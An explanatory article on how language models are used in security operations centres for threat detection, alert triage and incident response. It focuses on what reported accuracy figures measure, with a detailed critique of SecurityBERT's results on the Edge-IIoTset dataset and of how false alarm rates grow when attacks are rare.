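# Language models for cyber threat detection and incident response: what the reported accuracy figures measure

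## How attacks are detected and handled, and where language models are used

Cyber threat detection means finding attacks on an organisation's computers and networks, and incident response means stopping those attacks and repairing the damage. In larger organisations, a security operations centre (SOC), made up of a team and its tools, usually does both.

Researchers and security companies now use large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large collections of text to process and produce language, for much of the work of detecting and handling attacks. The models label network traffic as attack or normal, investigate alerts, and propose responses to break-ins. Developers report accuracy near 98% for some of these tasks. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know where in its work a security operations center (SOC) uses the model and how the developers counted the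 model's mistakes.

### From break-in to alert

*CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the timeline of an attack on a large US federal agency in July 2024. The victim ran GeoServer, a program for publishing map data, on a machine open to the internet. On 30 June, a critical flaw became public that let outsiders run commands on a GeoServer machine without logging in. Attackers used the flaw on 11 July. Over the next three weeks they broke into another GeoServer the same way, moved on to a web server and then a database server, and installed Stowaway, a tool that relays traffic and gave them a path from their own machine into the internal network.

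All of this left records, which security staff call telemetry. Much of it consists of logs, which are entries that programs and machines write about events such as logins, commands, and web page requests. CISA found the attackers' initial scan of the GeoServer in the web logs. Networks also produce flow records. Each one summarizes a single connection with details such as its duration, ports, and packet and byte counts, but not its content. Stowaway's outbound connection to the attackers' machine on port 4441 is the kind of activity that would appear in flow records.

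Logs are of little use while they are spread across hundreds of machines, so organisations copy them to a security information and event management system (SIEM), a searchable store of logs and alerts. The Australian government's guidance *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) mentions the need to reconcile field names, as when one product writes "src_ip" and another writes "sourceAddress". *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of large SIEMs that take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day, which is too many to read by hand.

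Software therefore makes the first pass. A detection rule is a condition that someone wrote in advance, such as fifty failed logins from one address within a minute. A match produces an alert, a notice from a detection rule or model that some activity looks suspicious. Rules run in the SIEM, in intrusion detection systems that monitor network traffic, and in endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools that monitor individual machines. Rules can only match data that reaches them, and the federal agency's web server had no endpoint protection to collect it.

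### Triage

On 15 July, four days after the break-in, the victim's EDR tool detected Stowaway on the GeoServer and issued an alert that nobody noticed. The SOC reacted only sixteen days later, on 31 July, when the same tool flagged a suspicious file on the database server and further alerts followed.

The failure was in triage, the decision whether to dismiss an alert or escalate it to a person for deeper investigation. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, triage the alerts. Tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts handle major incidents and search for threats that have raised no alert.

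Most alerts that reach tier 1 are harmless. Many are what Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, call benign triggers. In these cases the rule matched correctly but the activity is legitimate on that network, which analysts can confirm only by checking the local context. Other alerts come from noisy rules. Tsegai and colleagues assembled 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity, and 433 of them came from one rule that fires on successful logins to a mail server. None of the 433 belonged to an attack. Analysts who face such alerts all day develop shortcuts. Ndichu and colleagues report that they suppress whole categories of alert or skim by the severity score that the tool assigned. A needless escalation wastes an analyst's time, while an alert that someone closes by mistake may never get a second look.

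### Response and recovery

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the wider process in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the third revision of its Special Publication 800-61 (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The publication distinguishes events from incidents. An event is any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. An incident endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or violates law or security policy. When an alert is raised, staff still have to establish whether an incident lies behind it.

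Nelson and colleagues group incident response under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, from policy to backups, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. When the previous version of the guidance came out in 2012, staff usually finished with an incident in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

Detect covers monitoring, analysing suspicious events, and declaring an incident once the evidence meets criteria the organisation set beforehand. Respond begins with checking that the incident is real and estimating its severity. Investigators then work out what happened and why. Containment stops the incident from spreading, for instance by moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. Eradication removes what the attackers left behind, such as malware and hijacked accounts, and closes the flaw they came in through. Recover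 means restoring clean backups, rebuilding machines, installing patches and changing passwords. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking the backups for signs of compromise before using them. Cutting attackers off quickly limits the damage, but it ends the chance to watch them and learn how far they got.

In the federal case, the SOC contained the database server, traced malicious activity back to the GeoServer and called in CISA. The victim had not tested its response plan for a long time, and the plan had no procedure for bringing in outsiders. CISA could not reach the SIEM remotely and had to wait for a change-control board before installing its own tools.

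Some organisations automate parts of the response with security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms, which run predefined playbooks that can, for example, block traffic or revoke a user's credentials. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* warns that a badly configured platform can misclassify normal behaviour as an attack and disrupt services.

### Where language models come in

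At the Detect stage, researchers train small encoder models to label flows or log lines. An encoder model converts an input into numbers that represent it in context, and a simple classifier turns those numbers into a label. BERT is the standard example of an encoder model. Developers either train such a model from scratch on security data or fine-tune an existing one, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples from the task. A model that labels flows as normal or as a type of attack is called a flow classifier. SecurityBERT, which has a reported accuracy of 98.2%, is a flow classifier.

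Alert investigation starts after an alert has been raised. The model is usually a general large language model (LLM) of the kind behind chat assistants. Developers can steer it by prompting, which means writing instructions, sometimes with a few examples, without changing the model's internal parameters. An LLM agent calls tools, such as log searches, in several steps before it answers. The systems that Tsegai and colleagues tested could retrieve other alerts from the same machine, search for records of an IP address or user name, and count how often an activity occurred. Each run ended with a decision to escalate or dismiss the alert and a written justification.

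At the Respond stage, an LLM proposes an ordered plan of actions, such as isolating a server, disabling an account and restoring files. There is rarely only one correct plan, so any accuracy figure depends on which plans someone decided beforehand to count as correct.

A good score in one of these uses is not evidence of how well a model would do in the others. Ndichu and colleagues separate upstream detection, which generates alerts, from downstream screening, which sorts them, and note that the quality of detection limits what screening can achieve. In the 2024 attack, a flow classifier might have flagged the Stowaway connection that ran through the unprotected web server. An LLM agent might have escalated the alert of 15 July, but it could have done nothing about a machine that issued no alerts.

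### Counting right and wrong answers

Flow classifiers and triage agents both end in a label, so the same bookkeeping works for both. Take attacks as the positive class, and compare the model's label for each item with the correct one. Every item then falls into one cell of a table, the confusion matrix:

| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Really an attack | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
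| Really normal | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | share of all items with the right label |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of the items flagged as attacks that really are attacks |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of real attacks that the model flags |
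| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of normal items that the model wrongly flags |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |

The false-negative rate, common in work on triage, is 1 minus recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a high F1 requires both to be high. Many classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an input counts as an attack. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms and increase missed attacks, as Google explains in its online machine learning course. Each reported figure therefore applies to one threshold.

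A flow classifier may have a dozen or more attack types to tell apart. Each class then gets its own precision, recall and F1, with that class as the positive one and everything else as negative. Two averages are common:

- Macro F1 = (F1 of class 1 + … + F1 of class n) / n. Every class counts equally, however rare.
- Weighted F1 = the sum, over all classes, of (items in the class / all items) × F1 of the class. Large classes dominate.

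Macro recall is the plain average of the class recalls in the same way.

Suppose there are 1,000 items, of which 10 are attacks. Model A flags nothing, so it classifies the 990 normal items correctly and misses all 10 attacks, which gives it an accuracy of 99%. Model B finds 8 of the 10 attacks and raises 20 false alarms.

| | Model A (flags nothing) | Model B (8 attacks found, 20 false alarms) |
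|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Precision | undefined (0 / 0) | 28.6% |
| Recall | 0% | 80.0% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 2.0% |
| F1 for attacks | 0% | 42.1% |
| Macro recall | 50.0% | 89.0% |
| Macro F1 | 49.7% | 70.5% |
| Weighted F1 | 98.5% | 98.3% |

Model B is the more useful of the two models, but it has lower accuracy and weighted F1 because 99% of the items are normal, which gives the normal class 99% of the weight. Model B's precision is poor even though it wrongly flags only 2% of normal items, because prevalence (the share of all items that are attacks) is low.

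Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found that two formulas are both called "macro F1". One is the average of class F1 scores given above. The other is the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall, which for model B gives 74.6% instead of 70.5%. The two can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so macro F1 scores are hard to compare unless reports state which formula they used. Opitz also shows that macro recall, unlike accuracy, precision or F1, does not change with the relative sizes of the classes, provided the model's error rates within each class stay the same.

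### Why a score on held-out data counts as evidence

A model can do well on its own training examples by memorising them, so developers divide their labelled data into three sets. They train the model on the training set, use the validation set to make choices during development, and calculate the reported score on the test set, which they should not use until the end.

The case for trusting that score is statistical. Fix the finished model and draw m new items at random. Each one is an independent trial, like a toss of a coin with unknown bias, and the average over many trials lies close to the true error rate. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

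true error ≤ test error + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

For 10,000 test items and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.014. If a classifier is 98% accurate on those items, its true accuracy is at least 96.6%, with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or how it learned, so the method works even for systems whose internals nobody can analyse.

The guarantee is considerably weaker when attacks are rare. Recall is the model's accuracy on attack items alone, so for recall, m is the number of attacks in the test set. With 10 attacks, the same formula gives a margin of 43 percentage points, so model B's measured recall of 80% is compatible with a true recall below 40%.

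The bound also holds only if the test items are independent of the training set and of one another, and come from the same distribution as the data the model will be used on. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that a developer who tries many models on one test set and keeps the best will underestimate its true error, sometimes substantially. Google's *Datasets*, a page of the same online course, says that a good test set should, among other things, contain no duplicates of training examples and represent real-world data. These conditions are difficult to meet with network attacks. A single scan can produce thousands of nearly identical connections, which are hardly independent of one another. Researchers seldom record their data on the network a SOC has to defend, and attackers change their tools.

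## How SecurityBERT reached 98.2% accuracy, and on which attacks it failed

SecurityBERT is a small encoder model that labels network traffic as normal or as one of fourteen kinds of attack. In *Revolutionizing Cyber Threat Detection with Large Language Models*, Ferrag, Ndhlovu and colleagues (2023) reported that it correctly labeled 98.2% of their test traffic, to their knowledge the highest accuracy anyone had reached on that data. In an early version of the paper, they also used FalconLLM, a general-purpose model, to suggest responses to the attacks SecurityBERT found.

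SecurityBERT is an influential early case of a language model used as a flow classifier. Ferrag and colleagues published the paper in IEEE Access in 2024, and it has since received 244 citations in Scopus. Other researchers have compressed the model, retrained it and reused the paper's comparison table. The paper is more useful to a sceptical reader than most because it includes precision, recall and F1 for every class.

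### The data

Mohamed Amine Ferrag also led the team that built the test data, *Edge-IIoTset* (Ferrag, Friha and colleagues, 2022). The team set up a laboratory network with more than ten types of Internet of Things (IoT) device, including sensors for temperature, water level, soil moisture and heart rate. They ran fourteen attacks against it, in five families: floods that overload a machine, information gathering, man-in-the-middle attacks, injection of hostile input into web pages and databases, and malware. They kept 61 of 1,176 candidate features.

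On the dataset's download page, Ferrag, Friha and colleagues list separate recordings of each sensor's normal traffic and of each attack. They also supply two merged files, one for deep learning and one for traditional machine learning. The deep-learning file has 2,219,201 rows, and 73% of them are normal traffic.

Each row of the dataset mostly describes one packet rather than a whole connection, although Ferrag and colleagues call it a flow. The columns show this because their field names come from Wireshark, a program that dissects individual packets, as Galal (2026) notes in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, an audit of the dataset.

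### Turning a row into a sentence

BERT was built for English text, but these rows are mostly numbers, so Ferrag and colleagues encoded them with a method they call privacy-preserving fixed-length encoding.

SecurityBERT's developers first removed IP addresses from the network traffic data, because these identify particular machines and a model that memorised them would be no use on another network. They also removed timestamps, full web addresses and raw payloads. For each remaining column, they joined the column name, a dollar sign and the value into one string, then put it through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same input always gives the same output, but the slightest change to the input gives an unrelated one.

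The example below is the paper's web request to port 443, with a few other columns added. Its hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Column | Value | Joined string | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ip.src_host | 192.168.0.101 | column deleted | |
| frame.time | 10:42:07 | column deleted | |
| tcp.dstport | 443 | tcp.dstport$443 | 9f3ac2 |
| http.request.method | GET | http.request.method$GET | 41d07e |
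| mqtt.topic | 0 (field absent) | mqtt.topic$0 | c85b16 |

The row becomes the "sentence" 9f3ac2 41d07e c85b16, and so on for the remaining columns. Including the column name distinguishes, for example, port 80 from a length of 80.

A tokenizer then cuts the sentence into pieces from a vocabulary of 5,000. It uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pair of symbols that most often occur together. A hash such as 9f3ac2 might become "9f", "3a" and "c2". The pieces go through a transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT. A final layer then produces fifteen scores that add up to 1, with one score for normal traffic and one for each type of attack. The highest score decides the label.

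Hashing discards the numerical relationships between values. Ports 443 and 444 are adjacent numbers, but their hashes are no more alike than those of 443 and 60,000. The same is true of packet lengths and counters. A decision tree can learn a rule such as "longer than 1,000 bytes", while a model that reads hashes has to learn each value separately and cannot use a value it did not see in training. Ferrag and colleagues present this as a benefit because tiny deviations become distinct data points. Hashing does suit attacks that repeat the same values thousands of times, such as floods, but it is hard to see the advantage for attacks that vary.

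The privacy protection is also weaker than the name suggests. There are only 65,536 possible ports, and the published algorithm doesn't mix in a secret key, so anyone who knows the hash function can hash every port and look up the original.

SecurityBERT also loses data because it accepts at most 512 tokens of input. By the paper's figures, an encoded row takes between 619 and 737 tokens, so every row loses between 17% and 31% of them. If the columns kept their original order, the missing ones came from the end of the list, whose last column is a field of Modbus, a protocol for industrial equipment.

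Ferrag and colleagues first pre-trained the model on encoded traffic without labels, then added the fifteen-way output layer and fine-tuned the whole network on labelled rows. They give the size of the training data as 661,767,168 tokens, which is exactly 512 times the number of normal rows in the training set (1,292,514). This suggests that pre-training used only normal traffic.

### How large the model is

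The paper gives three different layer counts. Its introduction describes a 15-layer architecture, one table lists four encoder layers, and another lists two. The 15 may include smaller components such as dropout and normalisation, but four and two cannot both be right. The tables also give different layer widths and vocabulary sizes.

The reported total of 11,174,415 parameters settles it. The four-layer table, with a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 30,522, gives:

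| Component | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings (30,522 × 256) | 7,813,632 |
| Position and type embeddings, normalisation | 132,096 |
| Four encoder layers (4 × 789,760) | 3,159,040 |
| Pooling layer | 65,792 |
| Output layer (256 × 15 + 15) | 3,855 |
| Total | 11,174,415 |

The parameter count matches exactly, whereas the two-layer configuration would have only about 1.1 million parameters. The count also implies that 58% of the parameters are unused, because the tokenizer has 5,000 entries and some 25,500 rows of the embedding table are for tokens that never occur.

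Ferrag and colleagues report that SecurityBERT takes up 16.7 MB, but its 11.2 million parameters would take up 45 MB at the usual four bytes each. Adjewa, Esseghir and colleagues (2026) also got 45 MB when they rebuilt SecurityBERT to compare it with a smaller design of their own in *Parameters efficient language model with latent cross-attention for IoT intrusion detection*. The discrepancy doesn't affect the accuracy figure, but it would be a problem for anyone trying to rebuild the model from the description.

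### The score, class by class

Ferrag and colleagues split the rows of each class 80/20 into training and test sets, though some rows from two classes are missing without explanation. The test set has 441,371 rows, of which 323,129 are normal.

| Class | Test rows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 323,129 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ICMP flood | 23,287 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
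| UDP flood | 22,007 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SQL injection | 10,241 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Password cracking | 10,031 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Vulnerability scan | 10,022 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| TCP flood | 10,012 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HTTP flood | 9,982 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| File upload | 7,527 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Backdoor | 4,972 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Port scan | 4,513 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
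| Cross-site scripting | 3,183 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Ransomware | 2,185 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Fingerprinting | 200 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Man in the middle | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Macro average | | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Weighted average | | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

SecurityBERT misclassified all 200 fingerprinting rows, which come from an attacker probing a machine to find out which operating system it runs. It correctly labeled only four in ten ransomware rows.

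Such failures barely affect accuracy. A program that always answered "normal" would reach 73.2% accuracy, with a macro F1 of about 6%. Fingerprinting accounts for 0.05% of the rows, so perfect results on it would raise accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points, but macro F1 by almost seven points.

SecurityBERT's 98.2% accuracy on 441,371 rows means about 7,945 errors. Multiplying each class's missed share (one minus its recall) by its size gives about 7,975 errors, which matches to within rounding, and nearly all of them are among the 118,242 attack rows. Accuracy on attacks alone is therefore about 1 − 7,945 / 118,242, or 93%. Three flood attacks, which are nearly trivial to recognise, make up 55,306 of those rows and have almost no errors. On the other eleven attack types, the model was right about 87% of the time.

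The score of 1.00 for the Normal class is rounded to two decimals, so it is consistent with up to about 1,600 false alarms among the 323,129 normal rows.

If the test rows are independent, chance in their selection explains very little of the accuracy, because the statistical bound for held-out data gives a margin of only 0.2 points for 441,371 rows. But Galal found 309,530 duplicates in the same file after cleaning. The class totals show that Ferrag and colleagues kept every normal row, so copies of the same row could be in both the training and test data, which tends to inflate the score.

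Ferrag and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve for each class, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen row from the class a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen row from outside it. For fingerprinting the area is 0.9916, which they call "still indicative of strong performance", but it does not indicate that for so rare a class. On average, 0.84% of the other rows score higher than a fingerprinting row, and 0.84% of about 441,000 rows is some 3,700. Since there are only 200 real cases, a list sorted by score would be mostly false alarms for a long way down.

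### Do the confused classes resemble each other?

Ferrag and colleagues acknowledge both weak classes. They report that the model mistook most of the missed ransomware for backdoor traffic, and a considerable share of the fingerprinting for a flood of ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command. They argue that these errors have no real consequence in practice because the classes in each pair look much alike.

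The table lists 4,972 backdoor rows, with a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.82. The model therefore applied the backdoor label to roughly 1,030 rows of other kinds, or at most about 1,070 allowing for rounding. It missed around 1,310 ransomware rows, so the claim that most of these were labelled backdoor can be true, but at least 230 must have received some other label. The table is harder to reconcile with fingerprinting rows being labelled ICMP flood. The ICMP flood class has 23,287 true cases and a precision of 1.00, which would drop to 0.99 if the model had applied that label to more than about 117 rows of other kinds. At least 83 of the 200 fingerprinting rows must therefore have received a different label.

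Whether the confusion is harmless depends on how the label is used. If any attack label simply raises an alert, a backdoor alert on a ransomware row is good enough, but that use doesn't need the fourteen-way classification on which the paper's headline rests. If the label determines the response, the two errors differ. The dataset puts ransomware and backdoors in the same malware family, although ransomware calls for much faster isolation. Fingerprinting and ICMP floods belong to different families. A flood calls for filtering traffic, while fingerprinting is a warning that someone is choosing a way in. Ferrag and colleagues propose, as future work, to carry out mitigations automatically based on SecurityBERT's labels, and the confusion would not be harmless in that setting.

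Direct evidence also suggests that the classes are easier to tell apart than the reply implies. Adjewa and colleagues rebuilt SecurityBERT and reported recall of 95% for ransomware, 97% for backdoors and 72% for fingerprinting, with a macro F1 of 98.2%. They used a different split and a smaller share of normal traffic, and trained for up to ten passes over the data, compared with four by Ferrag and colleagues. Their per-class figures probably come from runs without hashing, because the smaller model's macro F1 in the same table is close to the 98.06% they report for it without hashing and well above the 94.55% with it. With hashing, they still place the smaller model only about two points ahead of SecurityBERT, which implies a macro F1 of roughly 92.5% for SecurityBERT, compared with 84% in the original. The low scores on rare attacks therefore owe much to how the original team encoded the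 data and trained the model. Fingerprinting was still the weakest class in both models that Adjewa and colleagues compared.

### The comparison with other models

Ferrag and colleagues base their claim of record accuracy on a table comparing SecurityBERT's 98.2% with fifteen accuracy figures from earlier papers, some by Ferrag's own teams. Those figures range from 67.11% for a decision tree to 97.14% for a hybrid neural network. Ferrag and colleagues did not rerun the earlier models on their own data split, so the comparison does not separate differences between models from differences in data preparation.

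The table has two entries for the same simple method, k-nearest neighbours, which labels a row by its most similar training examples. One paper reported 79.18% and another 93.78%. That gap of almost fifteen points is far wider than SecurityBERT's one-point lead over the best earlier result.

The decision tree's 67.11% is even odder, since answering "normal" every time would score higher on SecurityBERT's test set. The tree was probably tested on the smaller merged file meant for traditional machine learning, where by Galal's count only 15% of the 157,800 rows are normal. Accuracy figures from the two files are not comparable, so the table does not show that SecurityBERT beats a decision tree by 31 points.

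One more row compares SecurityBERT with BERT "without" the new encoding, which scored 51.3%. This row is the table's only evidence that the hashing helps, but its score, too, is below the 73.2% that a program would get by always answering "normal". A fine-tuned model that does worse than a constant answer usually points to a fault in the set-up. Adjewa and colleagues tested the encoding directly by training one model with and without it. Accuracy was 98.88% with hashing and 99.9% without, and macro F1 was 94.55% against 98.06%. The encoding lowered accuracy in that experiment, as one would expect from a step that discards the order of numbers.

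### Speed, and tests left undone

Ferrag and colleagues describe SecurityBERT as ideally suited to analysing real traffic on devices with limited resources. They measured 0.158 seconds per row, or about six rows a second, on an Intel Xeon, a server processor. At that rate, processing just the UDP flood rows in the test set would take nearly an hour. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics chip, processed about sixty rows a second.

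Adjewa and colleagues measured SecurityBERT at 0.75 seconds per row on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer much closer to an IoT device. Their own compact model took 0.013 seconds. Galal timed a decision tree, trained on a corrected version of the data, at almost 25,000 rows a second on a laptop-class chip. The hardware differs, so the ratio is rough, but no choice of hardware would close a gap that large. SecurityBERT could check a sample of connections on a quiet network, but it could not keep up with a busy network or a flood of traffic.

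The paper also includes a diagram of SecurityBERT running on a live network, but the only measurements given for it are inference times. The team did not test the model against an attacker who alters traffic to escape detection. They list adversarial attacks as future work, along with regular retraining on recent data. They examined the trained weights with a diagnostic program called WeightWatcher and concluded that the model generalises well to new data that closely resembles the training data. This modest claim does not cover traffic unlike the training data, which is what defenders worry about.

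### Later models with near-perfect scores

Other papers soon reported higher accuracy. *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware IoT Management* (2024) reports 99.89% for a BERT model fine-tuned on Edge-IIoTset, alongside several of the same borrowed baselines, including the 67.11% decision tree. Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Intrusion Detection in IIoT Networks*, used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. The survey by Habibzadeh and colleagues lists more high figures on other datasets.

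| Classifier | Data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| SecurityBERT | Edge-IIoTset | 98.2% accuracy, macro F1 0.84 |
| Fine-tuned BERT (*A Unified Framework for Context-Aware IoT Management*) | Edge-IIoTset | 99.89% accuracy |
| Autoencoder (Hasan and colleagues) | Edge-IIoTset | 99.94% accuracy |
| Compact transformer (Adjewa and colleagues), no hashing | Edge-IIoTset | 99.9% accuracy, macro F1 98.06% |
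| BERTIDS | NSL-KDD | F1 98.09% |
| IOV-BERT-IDS | Four datasets, including in-vehicle networks | F1 0.998 to 1.000 |

Habibzadeh and colleagues list SecurityBERT's macro F1 as 0.84 and say its ability to generalise is unverified. They describe another model, BERTIDS, as generalising poorly. Most other papers quote only SecurityBERT's 98.2% accuracy, and some change what that figure refers to. *Malware Detection at the Edge with Lightweight LLMs* (2025) describes SecurityBERT as a malware detector, although only three of its fourteen attack classes are malware.

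So many different methods score near 100% on this dataset that we should suspect it is easy. Galal's audit found a possible reason. Many columns describe protocols that a given packet does not use, and the dataset fills those fields with a zero. The normal and attack recordings were processed separately, and the zero was written as "0" in one and "0.0" in the other. In four columns, three from the MQTT messaging protocol and one from DNS, this difference alone separates every normal row from every attack row in both merged files. The preparation instructions on the dataset's download page include treating these columns as categories, which preserves the difference.

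Galal trained six standard classifiers by that recipe on the deep-learning file, with the simpler task of telling attacks from normal traffic. All six reached an accuracy of 1.0000. One was naive Bayes, a crude method that treats every column as independent, and its perfect score is a strong sign that the label is hidden somewhere in the data. Galal then gave absent fields a single spelling, removed duplicates and replaced long text values with summaries of their structure. Accuracy fell to 96.9% for the best classifier, which combines many small decision trees, and to 52.0% for naive Bayes.

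Galal did not test SecurityBERT. However, its encoding would preserve the artefact if the program that prepared the data read those columns as text, because mqtt.topic$0 and mqtt.topic$0.0 have unrelated hashes. Ferrag and colleagues illustrate their method with an absent web field hashed as "HTTP.METHOD$0", a spelling that occurs only in attack rows in the file Galal examined most closely.

SecurityBERT's errors are also consistent with it having relied on the misspelt zeros. The spelling of a zero reveals whether a row is an attack but little about which attack it is. SecurityBERT almost always told attacks from normal traffic, but it sometimes misidentified the attack. A model that picks the right label out of fifteen 98.2% of the time must also separate normal from attack traffic at least that often, which is better than Galal's best result on the corrected data. Duplicates and misspelt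 zeros are the simpler explanation for the higher score, though SecurityBERT may extract more from the remaining columns than the tree-based model does. Retraining SecurityBERT on the corrected data would settle the matter.

When Adjewa and colleagues rebuilt SecurityBERT and trained it on Edge-IIoTset, it flagged 0.001% of normal rows as attacks. On CICIoT2023, a different IoT dataset, the same design flagged 3.84% of them. It detected 52% of the port scans in CICIoT2023, compared with nearly all of those in Edge-IIoTset.

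Galal does not claim that the problem invalidates every result on Edge-IIoTset. It does not affect studies that use only numeric columns, because 0 and 0.0 are equal as numbers. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026), published in November, still uses the deep-learning file but keeps only numerical features. Few of the other papers with near-perfect scores describe their data preparation in enough detail to tell whether the artefact affected them. Hasan and colleagues, for instance, reported no errors on 30,440 test rows. Galal notes that the artefact would produce this result, but could not confirm the cause without the full list of columns they used.

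## What precision becomes when attacks are rare, and what product accuracy claims count

Attacks make up 27% of the rows in SecurityBERT's test set, but nearly all traffic on a real network is normal. Cleaning the data would not fix this difference. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, so precision measured on the test set does not carry over to a SOC.

### How precision depends on prevalence

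Take N items, of which a share p are attacks. A model with recall r flags rpN of the attacks. If its false positive rate is f, it also flags f(1 − p)N of the normal items. Dividing the flagged attacks by all flagged items gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The formula is an application of Bayes' theorem. Axelsson (2000) used it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* to argue that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. The argument starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because false positives among the healthy far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the condition is when judging a positive result.

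Axelsson then imagines a small site with a few dozen computers that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, give a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one normal record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. Reducing its recall to 70% would lower precision by only eight points. The false positive rate matters far more. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of 2%.

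A rearranged formula shows why:

precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × p / (1 − p)

The left side is the odds that a flagged item is an attack. Recall can't exceed 1, so a detector that catches most attacks can't improve these odds much without lowering f. For half of all alarms to be real, f has to be about as small as the prevalence.

The table gives the precision of a model with 98% recall at four false positive rates. At a 2% rate, the model is 98% accurate on both attacks and normal items. The lowest and highest rates are those Adjewa and colleagues measured for their rebuilt SecurityBERT on Edge-IIoTset and CICIoT2023.

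| Prevalence | f = 0.001% | f = 0.5% | f = 2% | f = 3.84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (SecurityBERT's test set) | over 99.9% | 98.6% | 95% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 66% | 33% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 16% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

All four models score well on the test set, but when one item in 100,000 is an attack, the 98% model raises about 2,000 false alarms for every real attack it detects.

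The 0.5% column matters because SecurityBERT's recall of 1.00 on normal traffic is rounded and could be as low as 0.995. False positive rates of 0.5% and 0.001% would both appear as a recall of 1.00. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the first gives a precision of 0.2% and the second 49%. Two decimal places are enough to compare classifiers on a test set, but a SOC needs at least five to judge whether it could use one.

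The calculation assumes that r and f stay the same when prevalence changes. This assumption favors the detector, because a new network also has different normal traffic, and f may rise a great deal, as it did for the rebuilt SecurityBERT.

Even with a second filter, most alerts can be false when attacks are very rare. Suppose a triage model with the same 98% recall and 2% false positive rate checks everything the first model flags, and the two make their mistakes independently. Each model then multiplies the odds that a flagged record is an attack by 49. Precision rises to 71% if 1 in 1,000 records is an attack, but only to 2.3% if 1 in 100,000 is. Two models that read the same records are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

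### How many alerts an analyst can handle

What a false positive rate costs depends on how much traffic there is and how long a person needs for each alert. The security company CrowdStrike (2025) assumes five minutes per alert when it estimates the time its triage product saves. At that pace an analyst gets through 96 alerts in an eight-hour shift without a break. On a network with a million flows a day, almost all of them normal, the workload would be:

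| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Analysts needed to read them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 52 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 208 |
| 3.84% | 38,400 | 400 |

Few organisations have such teams. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey in which the average organisation gets 4,330 alerts a day, has seven people to handle them, and investigates 37%. Each person therefore investigates about 230 alerts a day, which leaves about two minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. At five minutes per alert, the seven could investigate 672 a day, so a flow classifier on the million-flow network would need a false positive rate below 0.07% even if they did nothing else.

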